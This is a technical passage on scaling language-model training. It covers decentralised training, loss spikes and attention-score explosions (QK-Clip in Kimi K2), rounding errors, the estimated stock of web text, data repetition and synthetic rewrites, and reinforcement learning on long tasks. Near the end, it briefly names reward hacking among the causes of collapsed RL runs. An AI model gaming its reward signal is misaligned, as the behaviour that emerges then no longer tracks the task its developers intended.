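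In larger tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched the team's conventionally trained models while using about a hundredth of the network capacity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo outperformed ordinary data parallelism in some settings, and its relative performance improved as models grew. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

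Fragments matter at those speeds because a full copy of the 12-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes 38 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second, while one of 24 fragments takes 1.6 seconds. At the same speed, a fragment of the 5-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 11 minutes. If it had to arrive within two 5-second steps, as in Google's set-up, each site would need a link of about 330 gigabits per second. Dedicated fibre can carry that much, so the links are unlikely to rule out such a run.

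It is less clear whether such loose coordination would work for models several hundred times larger than Google's. DiLoCo also does not by itself reduce the number of sequential steps, because the separate groups take their steps at the same time. The 1.56 million updates in the example would still take 90 days.

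## Why larger models become unstable during training

Even when every chip in the cluster works, the numbers inside a model can grow until training fails. The usual sign is a loss spike, in which the loss falls slowly for days and then jumps within a few steps. It may soon return to its earlier trend, or it may stay high or keep climbing. A faulty chip can produce the same curve, so engineers have to rule that out.

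### What happens in a loss spike

Gradients usually grow before the loss does. *MSign* (2026) describes four models of 5 million to 3 billion parameters that collapsed during training. Just before each loss spike, the gradients grew exponentially, reaching sizes between 10 and 10 million.

The simplest explanation is that the optimiser overshoots. Suppose a parameter is at distance x from the bottom of a valley in the loss. The gradient is x times the steepness of the valley, k, so one step with learning rate η moves the parameter from x to (1 − ηk)x. If ηk is 0.5, each step halves the distance. If ηk is 2.2, each step carries the parameter to the opposite slope, 1.2 times as far from the bottom, and after 20 steps it is 38 times as far away as when it started. Training becomes unstable once ηk exceeds 2.

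*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this instability with a model that has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and these points form the floor of a valley whose steepness is w₁² + w₂². The valley is about 50 times steeper at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). If training starts in the steep part, the parameters swing between the valley walls by growing amounts and the loss spikes, until they land in a flatter part and settle. Whether spikes in large training runs happen this way is still an open problem.

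The optimiser can also contribute to instability. Most developers use some version of Adam, which divides each parameter's correction by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If conditions change suddenly, this average takes a few steps to catch up, and the corrections are too large in the meantime. *COPUS* (2026) reports spikes when its batch size increased mid-run and attributes them to this delay.

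Google reported in 2022 that the training loss of its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model spiked roughly 20 times. According to *COPUS*, the team restarted each time from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had set it off. Meta's team lowered the learning rate before restarting when its OPT model had similar trouble.

Developers have since automated recovery from these failures. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Their training software saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a monitor restarts the run or rolls it back when the loss becomes abnormal. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, processed 34 million tokens per step. Going back 250 steps repeats about 8.4 billion of its 15.1 trillion tokens, or 0.06%. Even 20 such rollbacks would add only about 1% to the run,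 so the main danger is a spike that keeps recurring.

Skipping data may only postpone the next loss spike, as Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found with small models in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. When they instead ignored the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss, the visible spikes disappeared but the model learned less well. They conclude that the data is only part of the cause, and that the parameters or the optimiser's running averages are already vulnerable when a difficult batch arrives.

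Some loss spikes need no intervention. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports several in two models trained on 304 billion tokens of text and biological data. The loss recovered within a few steps, and checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike did about equally well on held-out data.

### How attention scores grow

Engineers understand one cause of instability in some detail. It lies in attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets. For every token, the network calculates two lists of d numbers, a query q and a key k. The score that links token i to token j is

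s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where the dot means that the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It then gives each token a weight proportional to e^s. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its weight, and a lead of 10 gives it 22,000 times the weight. When scores run into the hundreds, a single token usually takes practically all of it. Small changes to the queries and keys then make no difference to the output, so the gradient no longer tells the optimiser how to improve them.

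The network gets the queries (q) and keys (k) by multiplying the same input by two matrices of parameters. If every entry in both matrices doubles, the scores quadruple. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, suspect that this is why scores can grow out of control. In their experiments, the scores rose because the queries and keys became larger, not because they became more alike.

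Higher learning rates and larger models both make the problem worse. Without a remedy, the tested models failed at lower learning rates as they grew, so a learning rate that works in a small model can be too high for a large one. Adding layers increased the models' sensitivity to the learning rate faster than widening the layers did.

One remedy is to rescale every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. If each has d entries with a root-mean-square of 1, no score can exceed √d, or 8 when d is 64. Many models then apply a learned scaling factor, which can raise this limit. Google researchers introduced the method after attention scores grew out of control in an image model with 22 billion parameters. It let Wortsman and colleagues train models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3.

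### The explosion in Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran into the same problem when it changed its optimiser to Muon. Muon calculates the correction for a whole matrix at once, while Adam treats each number separately. In Moonshot's earlier tests, models trained with Muon did substantially better than models trained with Adam on the same data and compute. But when the company scaled up, attention scores exploded more often with Muon, according to its announcement of the Kimi K2 model.

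*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000 in a trial model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. Scores that high usually cause loss spikes and sometimes make training diverge. Moonshot could not normalise the keys, because its design keeps them in compressed form and never fully reconstructs them when the model is in use. It also rejected the older method of capping the scores, because the queries and keys behind them can keep growing.

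Its solution, QK-Clip, rescales the query and key matrices. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads, and QK-Clip records the largest score, S, in each. If S exceeds 100, it multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(100/S) after the update. If S is 400, for example, it halves both matrices, which would bring the same score back to 100. Parts of the key calculation that several heads share need slightly different treatment. Only a few heads had exploding scores, so the rule leaves most of the model unchanged.

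Moonshot then trained the full model, with 1.04 trillion parameters and 32 billion active, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. The largest scores stayed at the limit of 100 at first, then settled into a lower range after about 30% of the training steps. The evidence that clipping prevented spikes at this size is indirect, because Moonshot reports no trillion-parameter run without clipping.

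Clipping and normalising seem to work about equally well. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compared them in small low-precision runs with four random starts, and their validation losses differed by less than 0.007. The paper's version of clipping began when scores passed 30, but scores had already reached 90 to 440 by the first check above that level.

Nobody has found one score that is dangerous for every model. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, all models with scores above 10,000 diverged, and a 10-million-parameter model got worse when the researchers forced its scores to around 1,000. Yet *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working model. More than 25 of its heads exceed 100 as part of their normal operation, and clipping them during further training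 did harm. Copying Moonshot's threshold into another model could therefore damage it.

### When rounding errors build up

Chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer bits, but these numbers are less precise. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent steps of 1/64 between 2 and 4, but only whole numbers between 128 and 256. The gaps matter most in the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token an output score and converts these scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule that attention uses.

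In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every output score doesn't change the tokens' relative chances. Two tokens with scores of 3.0 and 3.4 have relative chances of 40% and 60%, and so do two tokens with scores of 203.0 and 203.4. In BF16, however, 203.0 and 203.4 both round to 203, so the relative chances become 50% each.

Adam can cause this kind of shared drift. The gradients of the last layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, so they do not push all the scores in one direction. But Adam divides each gradient by a different number, so the sum is no longer zero, and the small excess accumulates over a long run.

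Chen and colleagues showed that the combination can ruin a run late in training. They trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends. Two runs with different learning rates looked nearly identical for most of training. Then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise and never came back down, which the researchers call a time-bomb spike.

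To test whether rounding caused the failure, they varied the precision of the last layer in a 28-million-parameter model. The run failed earliest with BF16 throughout and later with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. It remained stable to the end with 32-bit numbers, although the output scores grew in that run too. Training the last layer with a simpler optimiser, which does not rescale each correction separately, also prevented the failure.

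The experiments provoked these failures with high learning rates, small batches and no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters that delays the problem). The largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters. The results establish a mechanism, but they don't show how often it occurs in large commercial runs. Long runs are common. The 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter, compared with 240 in the 404-million-parameter test.

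Developers still move to numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory. *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* describes how DeepSeek chose the precision for each part of its V3 model. Most matrix multiplications used 8-bit numbers, a format in which neighbouring values between 128 and 256 are 16 apart. The running sums used 32 bits, and the output layer, attention and normalisation kept at least 16. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using 4-bit numbers for some of the weights during post-training. During pretraining, the chips exchange some gradients as 16-bit numbers to halve the traffic, and DeepSeek had to replace the usual method of adding them to keep the sums in 32 bits.

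### When each layer amplifies the last

Changing the network's design can also make training unstable. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers, so the original signal can pass through the whole network unchanged. Hyper-connections replace this single list with several parallel ones and mix them at every layer in learned proportions. A 61-layer model with two mixing steps per layer has 122 steps in total. If each step amplified the signal by only 5%, together they would amplify it by a factor of 385.

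*mHC* (2025) reports that hyper-connections made a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek unstable. DeepSeek's fix forces the mixing proportions to add up to one in both directions, so they can redistribute the signal but not amplify it. The gradients then stayed about as steady as in an ordinary model, and the final loss was 0.021 lower. In the scaling-law example at the start, the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.023. The two figures come from different data and models, but the comparison suggests why DeepSeek considered the fix worth the effort.

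Even the unstable version beat the ordinary model on all eight benchmarks, and the constrained version beat the unstable one on seven of them. After further engineering, the constrained connections lengthened the affected pipeline stage by 6.7% in V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters.

### What small models can predict

If engineers could find every instability in a small model first, each increase in size would become routine. Wortsman and colleagues provide the best evidence that this might be possible. They trained small models, one with only 2.4 million parameters, at unusually high learning rates and reproduced two failures known from large models: runaway attention scores and drifting output scores. The remedies used in large models worked just as well in the small ones.

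They also correctly predicted a training failure. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve to the largest attention score as models grew. From the curve for a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted that the score would exceed 10,000 in a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Every earlier model that reached that level had diverged. They trained the 4.8-billion-parameter model without normalised queries and keys, and it diverged with a score close to the predicted one.

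The same approach revealed a problem that few people had documented. Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 10^-8, to the number it divides by to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrink as models grow, and in the largest model they were about as small as this constant. When the two are equal, the correction is half as large as it should be. Lowering the constant to 10^-15 improved the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* lists a value of 10^-20, which would remove this problem for much larger models too.

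Settings tuned on a small model can also be reused on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues give rules for carrying over the learning rate and other settings without a new search. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, so in a layer ten times as wide, corrections of the same size tend to shift each output ten times as much. The rules therefore cut the learning rate tenfold for the main matrices. The team tested the method on translation, language modelling and image recognition.

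Models can still become unstable with good settings. When Wortsman and colleagues tested a version of these rules, the best learning rate stayed the same as models grew, but models at high learning rates still needed normalised queries and keys to stay stable. Their study focused on slow divergence and did not try to reproduce sudden spikes.

*K2-Horizon* tests the idea in full production runs. Its developers found in small experiments that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of active parameters, and the learning rates for all six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, follow that rule closely. Four of the models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. After adjustment for scale, their loss curves were nearly identical. This result strongly supports the view that the recipe is settled across about one order of magnitude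 in model size.

The 375-billion-parameter model followed the same learning-rate rule but still had loss spikes that required rollbacks. Size may not be the only reason, because the model used ordinary normalisation, while the four smaller models used a new form that limits how large any single number can become. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the new form lowers that limit from 72 to 36.

The results of the small experiments were also less clear for batch size. Halving the batch reduced training loss by 3% to 5% in three small models, but on held-out data two improved by about 1% or less and the third got slightly worse. The developers still chose the smaller batch for the largest model.

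### Failures at full size

So far, researchers have had more success using small models to explain known failures than to find new ones. Runaway attention scores had already disrupted the 22-billion-parameter image model, and drifting output scores had appeared in PaLM, before Wortsman and colleagues reproduced both problems in small models. They knew which numbers to watch because larger runs had already failed. Trial models of intermediate size have been more useful for catching problems early. Moonshot saw attention scores explode in a model a twentieth of K2's total size, and DeepSeek found the fault in hyper-connections at 27 billion parameters.

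*DeepSeek-V4* describes notable instability in the training of two models, one with 284 billion parameters and one with 1.6 trillion, each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint stopped the loss spikes only temporarily. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers. The router, which assigns each token to its experts, seemed to make these values worse, which in turn disturbed the routing.

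DeepSeek broke this cycle by choosing each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. This makes training about 20% slower, so the software does it only after a spike and a short rollback, and later returns to normal training. DeepSeek also limited certain values in the expert layers to between −10 and 10 throughout training. Together, these measures kept training stable with little overall slowdown. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the measures work, which makes it hard to predict whether they would be enough for a model ten times larger.

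DeepSeek presents these spikes as a typical difficulty of trillion-parameter models, but it does not say whether its smaller trial runs had them too. V4 was larger than V3, but it also introduced Muon and constrained hyper-connections, so size may not be what caused the spikes. The role of size is similarly unclear in most of the recent cases. Moonshot's scores exploded after a change of optimiser, and DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model became unstable after a change of design. A developer who kept the old optimiser and design might avoid much of this trouble, but would give up the gains that persuaded Moonshot and DeepSeek to change, and would need more compute or data to reach the same loss.

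## Finding enough training data

A larger run also needs more text, about 3.2 times as much for each tenfold increase in compute. At the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so the cost formula C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20. Solved for the number of tokens, this gives

D = √(20C/6)

The table's last column compares the result with a 2024 estimate that developers can use about 300 trillion tokens of public text.

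| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens needed | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 14% |
| 5 × 10^27 | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion | 43% |
| 5 × 10^28 | 20 trillion | 408 trillion | 136% |

The supply of training text grows much more slowly than the demand for it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text 3% a year. At those rates, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, while web text grows by 5%.

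Developers often use far more text than the ratio implies because they also pay to run the finished model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that this cost favours smaller models trained on more tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the formula implies only 2.1 trillion tokens for that much compute. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model with the same ratio of tokens to active parameters would need about 330 trillion tokens, so its developer would have to increase active parameters faster than training tokens.

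### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of training data, which Villalobos and colleagues revised in June 2024. The revision starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, these pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. Including the uncertainty in each number, the median is 510 trillion and the 95% range is 130 to 2,100 trillion. The researchers expect 10% to 40% of this text to be good enough for training after duplicates are removed. They then multiply the result by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

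*Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's own summary of the paper, estimates the effective stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Compute rises with the square of the token count, so this tenfold range in text becomes a hundredfold range in the compute at which the stock could run out, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The median forecast had a single run using the whole stock in 2028 (80% range 2026 to 2032), at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, after the stock had grown to about 400 trillion tokens.

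Epoch AI also calculated that developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they used five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio, and by 2025 if they used a hundred times as many. The 2025 date has passed, but DeepSeek trained its V4 models on 30-odd trillion tokens, only about a tenth of the stock. Outsiders can't make this comparison for every leading company, since OpenAI and Google did not report the dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

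The 2022 version estimated only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. Most of the thirtyfold increase comes from two research findings, that carefully filtered web pages train models better than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text does little harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) still cites the 2024 version.

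The stock of 300 trillion tokens already counts repeated use of the same text. If developers use each text three to five times, the stock contains 60 to 100 trillion different tokens, so a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would have to repeat some. Some kinds of text are much scarcer. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that, after filtering, one large multilingual collection has about 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

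### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff's team trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to measure what repetition is worth. They summarised the results in a formula:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen passes 10.5 times. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the original. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on one pass through 178 billion.

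The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. In runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through. Chai and Xiong measured this effect in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth nearly as much as fresh text, but at 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens had lost half their value, on average, after four or five passes. The earlier formula still puts their value at about 90% at that point. Part of the difference arises because the formula can't describe a model that ends up worse than it was after one pass, which happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check.

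They also found a limit on model size. With 500 million different tokens, they predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Within the range they tested, using more compute makes the model worse, whether it goes to more parameters or more passes. In separate tests with a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion.

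The order of repetition also matters. When the software repeated each block of text several times before starting the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte (measuring loss per byte instead of per token allows comparison between models with different tokenizers). A developer can avoid this by spreading the repeats over the whole run.

### Learning more from each token

Chai and Xiong used the same training settings however they divided compute between parameters and passes over the data. Kim's 2025 study suggests that better settings would move the limit. Kim's team used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When the team raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength, performance kept improving with model size.

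They improved the result further with ensembles, training several models separately on the same text from different random starts and averaging their predictions. One explanation for the improvement is that each model picks up different patterns in the text. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. They extrapolated that this factor would reach 5.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but they trained a single model of 300 million parameters on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

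Saving data this way takes a great deal of compute. Even at eight passes each, the five models need more than 5,000 times the compute needed to train on 200 million tokens at the 20-to-1 ratio. A developer with 3.75 times as much text would need only about 14 times the compute to use it at that ratio. The method therefore suits a company that has plenty of chips but little text, but the companies that train the largest models are short of chips too.

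The study reports its largest gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold, on mathematical text. Starting from an existing model with 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained an ensemble of eight models on 4 billion tokens. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain comes from better settings, because the single model used the original ones. A smaller batch alone had raised the average on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

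Q Labs' blog post *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims a tenfold gain in data efficiency for general text. Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens.

### Text that models write

AI models can generate plenty of synthetic text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model that trains on another model's output can lose information about the original human text. If each generation trains on the output of the last, the text becomes steadily more uniform and less realistic, which researchers call model collapse.

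Mixing in human text reduces the danger. Kim's team had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did better than the first. Synthetic data is also safer when software can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and programming but not in ordinary prose. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples.

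Developers therefore often have a model rewrite existing documents instead of inventing new ones. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) again used 200 million tokens and a 300-million-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Adding these rewrites worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text, but the benefit had nearly stopped growing by the 32nd version. The factor rose to 1.64 when all versions of a document were joined into one long text, and to 1.80 when explanations of how each part of the document leads to the next were inserted. With both methods, the benefit showed less sign of levelling off.

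These gains may partly come from the rewriting model's own knowledge, since it had learned from far more text than the small model saw. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely removed this advantage. They gave models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters only 5 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass through the same text. The rewriter's only other source of knowledge was 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten to show it the task.

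At every size, models trained on a mixture of the original text and its rewrites reached a lower loss than the best model trained on the original alone. With the original alone, the 3-billion-parameter model began to overfit after three passes. As the compute budget grew from three passes' worth to 24, the best share of rewritten text for that model rose from 13% to 71%. On question answering, however, the original text alone remained better up to a budget of six passes. Rewriting also takes compute. With a rewriter as large as the model, reading the original and writing the new version takes about two-thirds as much computation as training on the result.

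In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture with 32% rewritten text. This time they had plenty of natural text, and an outside model did the rewriting. The average error fell from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte, within 1.1% of what their scaling law had predicted from runs with far less compute. But about a third of this improvement came from one collection of code, which the rewriter's training data had covered better. On Wikipedia articles the error fell only from 0.726 to 0.716, and on one general web collection it did not fall at all. Rewriting supplied knowledge that the natural text lacked, but added little where the text was already good. The 5-billion-token experiment is therefore better evidence about a shortage of text.

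### Code, images and private messages

Other kinds of data can partly replace prose. Muennighoff's team mixed Python code into the training text of models with 4.2 billion parameters and found that this could double the effective number of tokens, even on tasks involving only ordinary language. Adding code helps more with a language that has little available text, such as Basque, than with the largest English models, whose developers already use code and want more of it.

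Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and the videos to 1,350 trillion, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage. Their conversion is rough because it counts each image or second of video as 30 tokens. In his calculation about the four-year-old, LeCun counts about two million bytes for each second of vision. The usefulness of the videos depends on how much a model can learn from each second, which nobody has measured at scale.

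Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a thousand trillion tokens. Using all of this would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, according to the same estimate. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of it. Paying people to write would be slow. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

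### Whether data has peaked

In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports his argument that compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He compared the internet's text to a fossil fuel, created once and then used up. He also says that "we've hit peak data" in the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. Members of an OpenAI training team have also said that data had become their constraint.

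Sutskever's claim is narrower than the slogan, because he also said that existing data could take AI further (Low, 2024). He named agents and synthetic data as what might come next. RL is another way to improve a model without new text. Sutskever was right that the supply of text hardly grows, but he didn't estimate how much compute the existing text can support. In 2023, Amodei estimated only a 10% chance that a data shortage would halt scaling.

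People who reject an endpoint reply that the amount of useful text depends on the methods developers use. The thirtyfold increase in the estimate between 2022 and 2024 supports them, because it came from better filtering and repetition, with hardly any new text. Epoch AI expects further methods to succeed as companies spend more on them. Even without new methods, a developer could keep the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and enlarge only the model. Limited data would still hurt performance at any model size, but Epoch AI estimates that enlarging the model would bring gains equal to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains levelled off.

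The measured gains in data efficiency can also be converted into compute. If a method makes a text dataset as useful as one k times as large, the token formula allows k² times the compute at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The last column assumes that gains found in small experiments would hold in the largest runs.

| Method | Largest test of the gain | Text worth | Orders of magnitude of compute |
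|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes through the text | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion different tokens | 3.7 times | 1.1 |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | five models of 1.4 billion, 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | 1.1 |
| Larger ensemble (Q Labs) | ten models of 1.8 billion, 100 million tokens | 10 times | 2.0 |
| 32 rewrites per document | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 1.48 times | 0.3 |
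| Rewrites with inserted explanations | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 1.80 times | 0.5 |

A developer can't add these rows together, because the estimated stock already includes the first one and the ensembles also repeat their text. But Kim and colleagues found that rewriting still helps when combined with an ensemble.

Each gain in data efficiency also happens only once. If compute grows fourfold a year, the need for text doubles every year, so even a tenfold gain would cover little more than three years of growth. Researchers would then need new methods again and again, as people who expect an endless series of engineering problems predict. If researchers stopped finding new methods, data would become the limit that Sutskever described.

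The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Chai and Xiong show that, with ordinary settings, a fixed collection of text limits how large a model can usefully be and how many passes through the text are useful. Roberts and colleagues show that a model can get more out of its own training text with hardly any outside help, which is difficult to reconcile with a fixed limit. But their experiment used 5 billion different tokens, and the developers the shortage would affect have at least ten thousand times as many.

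## Scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks

RL needs tasks, a way to score attempts at them and a very large number of attempts, but no new text. Companies have quickly increased the compute they use for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

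### One step of reinforcement learning

In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, 64 of 80 GPUs generate attempts at mathematics problems and the other 16 train the model. The generators make 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. An attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. A program scores each attempt +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The software then compares each score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so a correct attempt is 1.5 above it and a wrong one is 0.5 below. The trainers adjust the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. They then send the new parameters to the generators, which use them for further attempts.

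### When one attempt takes eight hours

On short mathematics problems this cycle is fast. The first 1,000 updates took about 1,500 GPU-hours, which is 19 hours on 80 GPUs.

Suppose instead that the model has to build a piece of software and each attempt takes 8 hours. If the trainers wait for all the attempts to finish before each update, 1,000 updates take 8,000 hours, or 333 days. Adding GPUs allows more attempts at once but doesn't make any single attempt finish sooner. Attempts also differ in length. If most take 2 hours and the slowest takes 8, most of the generators are idle three-quarters of the time.

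Developers therefore overlap the attempts with the updates, so the model learns from attempts by older versions of itself. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways to do this. In the older method, the generators produce a large batch of attempts, and the trainers make up to eight updates from it before the next batch. In the newer one, PipelineRL, the generators never stop. They receive new parameters after every update and use them to continue unfinished attempts, so several versions of the model may contribute to one attempt. The two methods reached similar final performance, but PipelineRL needed less compute because fewer GPUs sat idle. It worked equally well whether the trainers could run four or eight updates ahead of the generators.

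Long tasks could push the delay well beyond eight updates. Khatri and colleagues' longest run on their main model had 7,400 updates. To fit that many into 90 days, a developer would have to make one every 17.5 minutes, and the model would change 27 times during an 8-hour attempt. With 768 attempts per update, about 21,000 attempts would have to run at once, each with its own copy of the files and programs it works on. If the developer made only 1,000 updates in 90 days, the model would change fewer than four times during each attempt, but it would also have fewer chances to learn.

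The training software can partly correct for outdated attempts. It multiplies each token's contribution by a weight, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the generator chose it. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 12% gets a weight of 1.2. The weight can become very large for rare tokens, so most methods limit it. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO, which caps the weight, and found that caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results.

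Long attempts also cause trouble when they reach the length limit before the model has answered. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, training usually became unstable once the software cut off 10% to 15% of attempts, and performance did not recover by itself. Their first recipe broke down in this way after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Their final recipe inserts a sentence telling the model that time is up and it should answer now. With that and other changes, the share of attempts cut off stayed below 5% for over 90% of training.

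### Two programs that run the same model

Even when there is no delay, the attempts may not match the model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that RL systems use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to calculate gradients. Both programs load the same parameters, but they give the same token slightly different probabilities because they use different numerical precision and add numbers in a different order.

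The order of addition matters because of rounding. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers. A program that adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right rounds 257 down to 256 both times and ends with 256, while a program that adds 1 + 1 first gets 258.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to numerical differences between programs. *Relax* (2026) describes how a tiny difference can change which experts the router chooses, so the same token takes a different path through the network in each program.

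The errors also add up over an attempt. Suppose the two programs disagree at random by about 1% on the probability of each token. The logarithms of the probabilities they give the whole attempt then typically differ by 0.01 times the square root of the number of tokens. This means the programs typically disagree about how likely the attempt was by a factor of 2.7 after 10,000 tokens and about 22,000 after a million. Software that corrects each token separately avoids such extreme weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that this corrects only the choice of the next token, not how likely the model was to reach that point.

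Engineers had trouble showing that these differences make training runs collapse, because badly chosen settings, faulty rewards and reward hacking can do the same. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents a generator called VeXact whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. Comparisons with this baseline showed that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

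Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Some adjust the weights described above. *QaRL* (2026) distinguishes a version that caps large weights from one that throws out samples whose weights are too large. The second could discard a growing share of the data as attempts get longer.
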